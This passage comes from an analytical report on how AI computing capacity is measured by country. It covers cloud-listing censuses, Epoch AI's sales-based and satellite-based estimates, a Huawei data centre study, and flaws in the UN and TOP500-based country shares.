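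This improves on the 2023 census, which left out Google's TPUs and other chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought that TPUs alone probably made up a significant fraction of all AI compute. But the tiers rest partly on expert opinion, and their boundaries can move. The 2023 census counted the V100 as an inference chip, but it is now classed as good enough for fine-tuning. That change alone would move all thirteen countries of the Compute South up a grade. The OECD's list also puts Google's TPU v3 in both Tier 1 and Tier 2.

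Shares of zones can mislead too, because a country with few zones can easily get a high share. In 2023, Israel's only cloud region offered A100s, as did 18 of the 27 regions in the United States. Under the OECD's current way of reporting results, Israel would have scored 100% and the United States 67%.

### Eight chips or 100,000

Like the count of regions, the tiers don't account for size. A zone with eight A100s and a zone with 100,000 of Nvidia's much newer B300s are both Tier 1. A start-up could fine-tune a modest model in the first zone if nobody else was using it, but only the second could train a leading model. Even the A40, a weaker chip than the A100, is enough to put a zone in the top tier.

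None of the ten interviewees, including the three who worked for cloud companies, would or could say how many GPUs any region had, or where to find out. Large customers do not learn much more. The *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023), a plan for using commercial clouds in two particle physics experiments at CERN, says that the capacity of regions and zones is confidential. Cloud companies' staff will advise the physicists on which regions are big enough for their work, but give few details.

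The interviewees agreed that they expected American regions to have more GPUs of any given type than regions elsewhere, so a count of regions probably understates the American lead. China may have made up for its slower chips by installing more of them. For most other comparisons, even the direction of the error is unknown. In 2023 Malaysia and Peru each had one region with V100s, and a lender could not tell from the listings which country had more compute.

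### Compute that is not for rent

A count of rental offers leaves out Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in early 2024 that the company was investing in a stock of GPUs that Lehdonvirta and colleagues put at 340,000 H100s and A100s, but any that Meta installed would not count toward the American total. The count also leaves out state-owned machines, which can make the result wrong for a whole country. Finland belongs in the Compute Desert on the 2023 figures because its one cloud region offered none of the listed GPUs. But Finland has LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs made by Nvidia's rival AMD. A Finnish researcher may well have had better access to compute than one in Italy, which was in the Compute North.

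The census's count of zero H100s in China means only that cloud companies do not say they have any there, as TIME pointed out in its report on the census. One interviewee thought any smuggled chips were probably in private clusters, since a public cloud company that openly offered them could lose its supply of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling suggest that a list of rental offers could miss a great many chips.

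Chips can also move from private to public use. A technology company may keep a new cluster for itself, then rent it out a few years later when it has something better. The country's rentable compute then grows, even though the chips may have been there for years.

### Providers outside the sample

OECD.AI covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. The OECD intends to add others, including Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, an American company that specialises in renting out AI chips. These are large omissions. Oracle is one of the five companies that together own most of the world's AI compute, and Huawei was in both earlier censuses. The current list also leaves out OVHcloud and Hetzner, two of the nine companies in the working paper.

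A country whose only AI chips for rent belong to Huawei would therefore appear on OECD.AI to have no AI compute, and would seem to gain some on the day the OECD added Huawei to its program. The same problem affects countries with strong local providers. Russia had no AI compute in the 2023 census, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues attribute to sanctions, but their sample included no Russian cloud companies. For a fair comparison over time, the OECD would need to publish a series for a fixed group of providers alongside the wider one.

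### Listed but sold out

A machine on a cloud company's price list may not be available to rent. In November 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company's large blocks of committed cloud capacity were mostly sold out through 2027 and that part of 2028 was also sold, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Amazon reserves some capacity for customers who rent without a long commitment, but users still reported trouble getting ordinary machines on demand from Amazon and other providers. In June, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) had linked businesses' difficulties in getting GPUs to shortages of memory and chip packaging.

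Such shortages can ease quickly. Later in November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, with sellers struggling to find buyers. A university looking for a few hundred GPUs might have found them much easier to get at the end of the month than at the beginning, although the tiers on OECD.AI stayed the same.

Price matters just as much. Renting 1,000 chips for four weeks would cost about $1.3 million at an assumed rate of $2 per chip per hour. A bank could afford to use a Tier 1 zone at that price, but most universities in poor countries could not. Cloud companies publish many of their prices, so the OECD could collect them with the same kind of program. Finding out whether chips are available to rent would be harder. Researchers could try to rent one in each zone every week and record how often they succeeded, but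 this would cost money and the results would hold only for small orders.

### What the listings are good for

Despite these faults, the method works in every country where the providers do business, including those whose governments have no interest in counting compute. No reporting law has yet matched that reach. The method also doesn't require companies to agree to take part. A company could block the count only by closing the interface or hiding its products, but its customers need access to both. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their lists accurate, at least about which chips they sell where.

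The census also takes little labor. Three researchers carried out the first one, and a program can now repeat most of it whenever the OECD likes. *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL) Data Repository* (Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues, 2026) provides a free dataset of the nine providers' availability zones by country for every year from 2006 to 2025. The dataset includes zones without AI chips, but it shows when the cloud companies reached a country and how fast they expanded there.

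Readers can also catch mistakes, because the underlying information is public. The 2023 census gives the EU 11 regions with GPUs, but its figures for member countries add up to nine. The text gives Latin America five such regions, while the table lists six. Neither error changes the overall picture, and readers can correct both using the table. If companies instead filed confidential returns with a ministry, nobody outside it could make such corrections.

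The listings are most reliable for answering yes-or-no questions about the companies they cover. A government can learn whether any of them offers a training chip on its territory, and a development bank can check whether a subsidised data centre offers any GPUs to customers. But the listings don't show how much compute there is. The OECD hopes to supplement them with figures on energy use and estimates of data centre capacity, which would at least distinguish a single rack from a site the size of Stargate Abilene.

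## How are chip sales and satellite images turned into estimates?

Cloud listings show which chips a country offers, but not how many. Epoch AI estimates chip quantities in two ways. It works top-down by converting chipmakers' revenue into a number of chips sold and dividing those chips among the buyers. It also works bottom-up, estimating how much power a data centre can supply to its computers and how many chips that power could run. It publishes the results in four databases, covering chip sales, owners, users and data centres.

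### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with that revenue, uses the company's comments to investors to split it among products, and estimates the average price of each product from press reports and analysts. The rest is a division:

Chips sold = revenue from that type of chip ÷ average price per chip

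Dividing the revenue from a chip by its average price gives the number sold. If Nvidia earned $34 billion from a chip that sold for $34,000, it sold a million of them. If large buyers had negotiated the average price down to $28,000, it would have sold about 1.2 million. The same method works for AMD. Google's TPUs are harder to count because Google was their only direct customer until 2026, so they had no market price. Epoch AI instead starts from what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and estimates a price from the cost of producing them.

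Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the chip designers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. The count starts in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others, and it doesn't subtract scrapped chips. Epoch AI expects this to matter little, because sales have grown so fast that chips from the last two years make up most of the total.

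Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo models to express the uncertainty in its estimates. It gives each uncertain input, such as a price, a range of plausible values. The model draws a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The middle result becomes the headline figure, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. Most of the intervals for chip sales extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the headline figure. The intervals depend partly on judgement because the researchers choose the ranges.

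The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable, because the company has disclosed its total shipments of two recent chip generations, Hopper and Blackwell. Those for Amazon are the least reliable because, although its large data centres imply a minimum number of Trainium chips, the central estimate relies on indirect evidence and a few analysts.

### Dividing the chips among their owners

Nvidia does not publish what each customer buys, but it tells investors roughly how much of its data centre revenue comes from the largest ones. Big cloud companies accounted for about half in most quarters of 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners divides this revenue using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data centre products brought in about 88% of total revenue and Microsoft presumably bought few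 gaming chips, so Microsoft's share of data centre revenue was about 21%.

Omdia counted chips instead of dollars, estimating that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. To compare these estimates with Bloomberg's, Epoch AI scaled them so that the five companies together made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue. It chose 45% partly to match Bloomberg's total, so the two sources support each other on how purchases were split among the five companies, but not on how much they bought in total.

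These estimates were out of date by 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted them. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue from 11% to about 13%. Had the share stayed the same, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than before, which seemed unlikely while Meta was rapidly building AI data centres. Epoch AI left Microsoft at 21%, raised Amazon and Google from about 8% to about 9% each, and gave Oracle 7% or 8%, largely because Oracle's capital spending was around half of Meta's. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it lowered all five shares so that they added up to 53%, since Nvidia had put the combined share at slightly over half.

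There is little to check these shares against. Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips in 2024, which would have been about 12.5% of the 2.7 million that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold. That is close to the share Epoch AI gives Meta, but Meta never confirmed that it had met its target.

The other chips need fewer assumptions. Epoch AI assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. It puts a significant minority of the world's compute in a category called "Other", for which it has no full breakdown. This category includes any chips owned by a university or a small cloud company in a poor country. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the database about concentration among the largest owners, but almost nothing about the countries with the least compute. The database also does not record where an owner keeps its chips.

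### From cooling fans to megawatts

The bottom-up method starts by finding the data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database lists company announcements, news reports, social media and the group's older database of GPU clusters as starting points. The researchers also find some sites by accident, such as the new Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of a Meta data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

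In satellite images, an AI data centre can look like a warehouse, but it can usually be recognised by cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide whose author worked on Epoch AI's database, an analyst can identify such features when each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Identifying the small fans on some cooling units requires sharper images. A recent image of that quality costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, which limits how often outsiders can look.

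Local permits sometimes provide more detail. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit that lists the number and power of its planned generators. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites.

Cooling equipment is useful because almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. If analysts know how much heat the equipment can remove, they can estimate how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on visible features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area. It then applies two formulas:

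IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence.

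The method's estimate of cooling capacity at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, was within 1% of the figure implied by the building's permit. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model calculates a capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute remove about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, so the permit implies 211.7 MW. The permit confirms only the cooling capacity, not the number of chips inside.

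The method can fail, as it did at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The researchers mistook the site's air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat by evaporating water, and their model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. That was far too much for a building of that size, and about ten times what Epoch AI estimates for each building at Stargate Abilene. The researchers caught the mistake because the estimate was absurdly high, but they might have missed a smaller error.

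Judging by product specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, Epoch AI's estimates have been closer, falling between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence. It calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But the researchers tuned the model using the same reference values, so it may be less accurate for new sites. The Federation of American Scientists cites a less precise case, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published expectation of 300 MW.

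The method does not work at all on some buildings, such as a standard Amazon data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI therefore compares several kinds of evidence where possible. For Stargate Abilene it had six sources, including the substations, gas turbines and cooling units. These produced estimates of 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and the researchers judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

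Company statements also need checking. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows that builders had not yet finished the foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judges that the steel was still only nearing completion in August. An estimate based on the announcement would have overstated the data centre's progress by months.

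### From megawatts to chips

A few companies reveal which chips a site has and how many. For the rest, Epoch AI has to infer both. It looks up which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened, on the assumption that installation takes a quarter. A Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for instance, probably contains Nvidia's B200. The number of chips then follows from the power:

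Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead covers equipment outside those servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for all chips. Multiplying the two gives 1.74 for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack.

Suppose the cooling equipment implies that a site has 100 MW of IT power, the owner has been buying B200s, and each chip uses 1.2 kilowatts. With overheads, each chip needs 1.2 × 1.74 = 2.09 kilowatts, so 100,000 kilowatts can run about 48,000 chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts one B200 as about 2.5 H100e, so the site has about 120,000 H100e.

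If the true power is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate, the total is between roughly 86,000 and 168,000 H100e. There is a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside that range, even counting only errors in the power. The total also depends on the assumed chip. At 1.0 kilowatt per chip instead of 1.2, the same site would have about 57,000 chips and 144,000 H100e. Mistaking the type of chip can cause a larger error than misjudging the cooling. If the chips were Huawei's, the total could be as low as 48,000 H100e, judging by the ratio of compute to power that Epoch AI estimates for a Huawei data centre in northern China.

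Nvidia usually advertises a chip's speed "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the rated speed by skipping some of the arithmetic but is no use for most AI work, so Epoch AI halves these figures. An estimate that used the advertised speed for the B200 but the correct speed for the H100 would count each B200 as 5 H100e instead of 2.5. Product names can also cause errors. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so a report of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but it checks each case against other sources.

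The two methods are also not fully independent. The bottom-up method uses the database of owners to guess which chips a site contains. The database of owners, in turn, takes its figures for xAI, and some of its evidence on Amazon, from the study of their data centres. Epoch AI avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the ownership data. For xAI, however, agreement between the two databases is weak evidence that the figures are right.

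### The world's stock and its largest owners

The world total of more than 15 million H100e dates from the January 2026 launch of the sales database, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to about 20 million H100e. Not all of these were running. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. The evidence on installation times is thin. The cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year.

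A world total based on chips sold can differ by 40% from one based on chips in use, even if both are correct, so a reporting law would have to specify which to count.

The five hyperscalers' share of the total rose from 63% to 71% by the last quarter of 2025. The comparison stops there because Epoch AI had not finished its figures for early 2026. In a newsletter post on the same database, Epoch AI said the share had risen from about 60% to about two-thirds. Both versions show a rise of several percentage points, but they differ from each other by about half that amount.

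Google is the largest owner of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it has about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these come from its own TPUs, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

Two owners' intervals can overlap even when it is clear which owner has more. Suppose Epoch AI is sure that Microsoft bought more Nvidia chips than Meta, but unsure how many Nvidia sold. If Nvidia sold more than expected, both companies' totals would rise together. Their intervals might then overlap even though Microsoft's total was higher in every run of the model.

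### Why the biggest users own so little

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading American developers used at the end of 2025. The table compares them with Epoch AI's estimates of what each developer or its parent company owned.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval | Compute owned by the developer or its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Very little |
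| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | About 5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | About 2.3 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Most of what it used |

OpenAI rents compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so it hardly appears among the owners. Google owned about three times as much compute as its laboratory, DeepMind, used. Google has said that about half of its compute for machine learning goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as the systems that recommend content and choose advertisements. Meta, another large owner, also needs a great deal of compute for its recommendation systems, and it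 has started to rent from others.

Timing also accounts for some of the gap, because the ownership figures include chips that buyers had not yet installed. Allowing three months for installation, Epoch AI estimates Google's working stock at about 4 million H100e and DeepMind's share of it at slightly under half.

Altogether, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. The figure would be much higher if it included all the chips owned by their parent companies or by the companies they rent from. Which computing capacity to count as a developer's own is also debatable. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud and sells access to them. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI doesn't control it, but including it might add around 25%.

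The evidence varies greatly between developers. Only OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity over several years, reporting 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI had to assume which chips used that power, but a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a broadly similar answer. One of the main sources on Anthropic is an internal memo from its competitor OpenAI, which estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, Epoch AI has to judge how the parent companies divide their chips, so the upper end of each interval is more than two and a half times the lower end. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that some of the ranges in its models involve guesswork. The database launched without any Chinese developers, which Epoch AI attributes to its greater familiarity with the American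 industry.

A chip's user can also change suddenly while its owner stays the same. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Epoch AI's list of record-breaking data centres now names Anthropic as the site's user even in the entry for September 2024, when xAI was using the site itself. A reader who took the list as a history of each site's users would wrongly conclude that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 in 2024. An official register could avoid this by giving each user a start and end date.

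### Which data centres the database misses

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the data centre database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, on 16 September 2026. By 3 December, Epoch AI put the coverage at 46%. Epoch AI calculates this percentage by dividing the compute at the listed sites by the total in the sales database, so errors in either affect it. That helps to explain the wide 90% interval, from 30% to 79%.

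The database is more likely to miss some kinds of data centre than others. Most of those listed are in the United States, where permits are often online and the press follows construction closely. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make the database more balanced, but it can only add those it hears about. It focuses on data centres that opened in 2024 or later, and warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. The next section covers how these gaps affect countries' published shares.

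Satellite images alone are not enough to find every data centre. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find unknown data centres from images, since the buildings are often too generic to recognise and clouds can hide them. Smaller data centres may occupy part of an ordinary office or industrial building, with nothing distinctive outside, and a university's forty chips would not be detectable from satellite images at all. Any data centres in the poorest countries are likely to be small ones like these.

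The guide also cites two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips at a site, their type or their power use. According to the guide, images can still support broad estimates of capacity and independent checks on construction. Epoch AI's later work supports the guide on power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Heim and Pilz are still right about the type of chip, because Epoch AI gets that from sales records and company statements.

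### Measuring China from outside

Cottier and Bye's study of a Huawei data centre, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, applied these methods in China, where outsiders have less information. The site, in Horinger in the northern region of Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The researchers excluded one zone because its buildings had far fewer cooling towers than the others. The cooling model gave an estimate of 286 MW of IT power for the four remaining finished buildings.

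They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured ghosts around the fans, which indicates that the fans were turning. These signs suggest that three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. The local government announced in September that the fourth had passed a completion step, and Epoch AI allowed another three months for Huawei to install the servers.

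Because no image showed the chips, the researchers inferred their number from Huawei's estimated sales, allowing four months between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is worth about 0.76 H100e by Huawei's own figures, so the site had an estimated 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes the site building by building, but it reduces the site's capacity to 76% on the assumption that its racks are filled at the rate reported for the wider Horinger development area. The site's log therefore gives an expected capacity of about 216 MW for the four buildings, although the cooling could support 286 MW. If Huawei had filled every rack in the three working buildings, the estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e.

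As a check, Cottier and Bye calculate that the site would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. A result above 100% would have revealed a serious error, but a site half or twice the size would also have passed. Their main conclusion, that Horinger is far smaller than the world's largest AI data centre, is much more certain than the exact figure. That data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of its interval.

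The researchers found only two other AI data centres in China likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger in size. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that one of them, also in Inner Mongolia, has 123,000 H100e, and says that its chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. That uncertainty would affect a count of chips by owner or user, but it matters little for a count by location.

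Official Chinese figures are hard to compare with these estimates. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, gives Inner Mongolia's computing capacity as 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, or 3.63 × 10²⁰ operations per second, without stating the numerical precision. This would equal about 367,000 H100e in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 183,000 in 8-bit, less than the 204,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the two data centres alone. The 16-bit reading fits better, but the 8-bit reading could still be right if Epoch AI's estimates are too high or if some of the chips at the second site arrived after August. The official total might also include ordinary computers. The figure would have been a useful check on the satellite estimates if the government had stated the precision and the types of machine it counted.

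For China as a whole, the top-down method gives a total but few details. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. This estimate excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Satellite images could reveal a large data centre full of smuggled chips, but not how its owner obtained them or whether a customer in Beijing is renting the chips in a Malaysian building. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, another outside count that uses H100e, argues that the United States needs a know-your-customer scheme or something similar to learn how China gets around US export controls. Such a scheme would require cloud companies to check who was renting their chips.

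## How reliable are the published shares of countries?

The most prominent figures for countries' shares of AI compute come from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report attributes 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters to the United States, 15% to China and 10% to the rest of the world. The underlying dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute in March 2025. Other evidence suggests that the shares are roughly right for the United States, less certain for China, and perhaps too low by almost half for the rest of the world.

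### From a dataset to a headline

For the figures, the panel cites *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), a study of an Epoch AI dataset now called GPU Clusters. The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, and also searched country by country. They used a language model to extract names and chip counts from over 20,000 web pages. This produced about 2,500 possible clusters, which they checked by hand.

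To qualify, a cluster needed chips suited to AI and, on the day it opened, at least 1% of the speed of the world's leading cluster. The countries' shares are based on only 470 of the 825 recorded clusters.

| | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Recorded in total | 825 |
| Too small, or otherwise outside the definition | −99 |
| Possible duplicates | −92 |
| Possibly spread over several sites | −36 |
| Existence too uncertain | −15 |
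| Planned but not yet running | −113 |
| **Used to calculate the shares** | **470** |

The panel was therefore wrong to call them the 500 largest known clusters. Apart from the number, the dataset is not a ranking by size, because the entry threshold rose as the leading cluster grew. A cluster that opened in 2019 could qualify with the speed of about 35 H100s, while one that opened in March 2025 needed the speed of 2,000, so the dataset could leave out a new cluster many times larger than an old one it included.

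The main text of the panel's report includes the word "known", but its summary does not, and neither does The Next Web's launch-day story, *UN's first global AI science panel warns* (2026). *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) took the 75% directly from the original study and applied it to the whole world.

| Source | What the United States has 75% of |
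|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, abstract | Total performance in the dataset |
| Pilz and colleagues, conclusion | Global AI supercomputer performance |
| United Nations panel, main text | Computing power of the 500 largest known clusters |
| United Nations panel, summary | Computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers |
| The Next Web | Computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers |
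| Bianchini and colleagues | Global AI supercomputing power |

As the table shows, Pilz and colleagues stated the limitation in their abstract but omitted it from their conclusion. Epoch AI also omitted it when reporting another result from the dataset, describing the private sector's 80% as a share of "global AI computing capacity".

The Next Web also presented a count by location as a count by owner. The panel reported where the clusters were, but The Next Web wrote that the United States "controls" three-quarters of the computing power and that two countries "hold" roughly 90%.

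The data were 16 months old when the panel published them. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated for a recent year, more than two-thirds of the compute that existed in July 2026 was newer than the data. Epoch AI now calls the dataset deprecated and refers readers to its database of data centres instead.

### How far from 75% could the true share be?

Suppose a dataset covers a share c of the world's compute, and a country has a share s of the dataset. The compute recorded in that country is then c × s of the world's total. The other 1 − c could be anywhere. If none of it is in the country, the country's true share is cs. If all of it is there, the true share is cs + 1 − c. So:

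cs ≤ true share ≤ cs + 1 − c

With coverage of 15%, the middle of the researchers' range, the United States' share could be anywhere from 11% (0.15 × 0.75) to 96% (11% + 85%).

| | Share of the dataset | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 11.3% | 96.3% |
| China | 15% | 2.3% | 87.3% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 1.5% | 86.5% |

The gap between the limits is 1 − c, or 85 percentage points here, whatever the country's share of the dataset. A dataset would have to cover 90% of the world's compute to narrow the gap to 10 points. Even these limits assume that every entry is correct.

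The extremes are unlikely. If the United States has a share u of the unrecorded compute, its true share of the world's compute is cs + (1 − c)u. That is more than half if the United States has at least 46% of the unrecorded compute, and 62% if it has 60%.

Pilz and colleagues believe that the dataset is broadly representative, so that u would be close to 75%. But its coverage is uneven. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the dataset includes about 43% of Meta's compute, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It has less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. The missing Google and Apple hardware probably makes the American share too low, while the missing Nvidia chips make the Chinese share too low. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

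For China, there is an outside total to compare with. The market research firm IDC estimated that the country had 7.25 × 10²⁰ operations per second of 16-bit capacity at the end of 2024. Pilz and colleagues had recorded 1.46 × 10²⁰, or 20% of that. If the dataset covered 20% of China's compute but only 15% of the world's, it gave China too much weight. A correction is simple:

True share = share of the dataset × coverage of the world ÷ coverage of the country

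This gives China a share of 15% × 15% ÷ 20%, or about 11%, of the world's compute. The share would be 7.5% if the dataset covered 10% of the world's compute, and 15% if it covered 20%. IDC's total probably includes some hardware outside AI clusters, in which case China's share would be a little lower. The researchers found no comparable total for any other country.

Epoch AI's work on customs records provides a separate check. It gave shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. The same organisation produced both sets of figures, but from very different evidence, so their agreement on the United States is reassuring. The true US share seems much more likely to be between 65% and 80% than anywhere near 11% or 96%.

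The agreement is weaker for the rest of the world, which has 10% of the dataset but about 18% of the compute in the customs work. Most of the countries that compute reporting is supposed to help are in this group. The dataset's figures imply that the EU accounts for nearly half of the 10%, which leaves about 5% for the group's other countries, from Japan to Malawi. For a country with no clusters in the dataset, the formula allows any share from zero to 85%.

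Pilz and colleagues warn that adding a single system could significantly change the distribution. Their largest entry, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and about a sixth of the dataset's total 16-bit speed. Without it, the American share would have been 70%. For a small country, finding one university cluster could multiply its share many times.

### Why other rankings disagree

The American share of "AI compute" ranges from 20% to 75%, depending on what is counted. Some rows below add up to 101% because of rounding.

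| What is counted | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of known AI clusters, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI compute sold since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Systems on the TOP500 list, November 2026 | 33% | 4% | 64% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, end of 2024 | 20% | 17% | 64% |

The last two rows count facilities regardless of size, so they understate the share of the United States, which has most of the largest.

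The TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Its test, LINPACK, measures how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which suits scientific simulations, but AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Eagle is about 1.3 times as fast on LINPACK but nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. Entry to the TOP500 is also voluntary, and cloud companies have little reason to take a cluster away from paying work to run the test.

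China ranked first on the November 2026 TOP500 list by fastest machine but seventh by number of systems. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, led the list at 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. But China had only 18 systems on the list, while the United States had 163. American machines took the top three places on a related test that allows lower-precision arithmetic, and so is closer to AI work, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), an article in the Russian trade press. The same article gives LineShine's speed as 2,198 exaflops, which is a thousand times too high.

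The list is also becoming a worse guide to AI. Only 27 of its 500 systems were new in November, the lowest turnover in its history. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to demand for hardware from AI data centres, few of which have reason to enter the list.

The World Bank's figures on the compute divide have similar weaknesses because they also cover the world's 500 leading supercomputers. The Bank's shares of 97% for high-income countries and 1% for developing countries other than China leave about 2% for China, compared with 15% in the GPU clusters dataset. Much of the difference probably arises because Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 in 2022. China's share on the Bank's measure would have jumped in June 2026, when LineShine entered the list. The 1% for other developing countries also leaves out any cluster too small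 for the top 500.

Bianchini and colleagues use the TOP500 to track inequality between countries from 1995 to 2024. Their measure is the mean log deviation:

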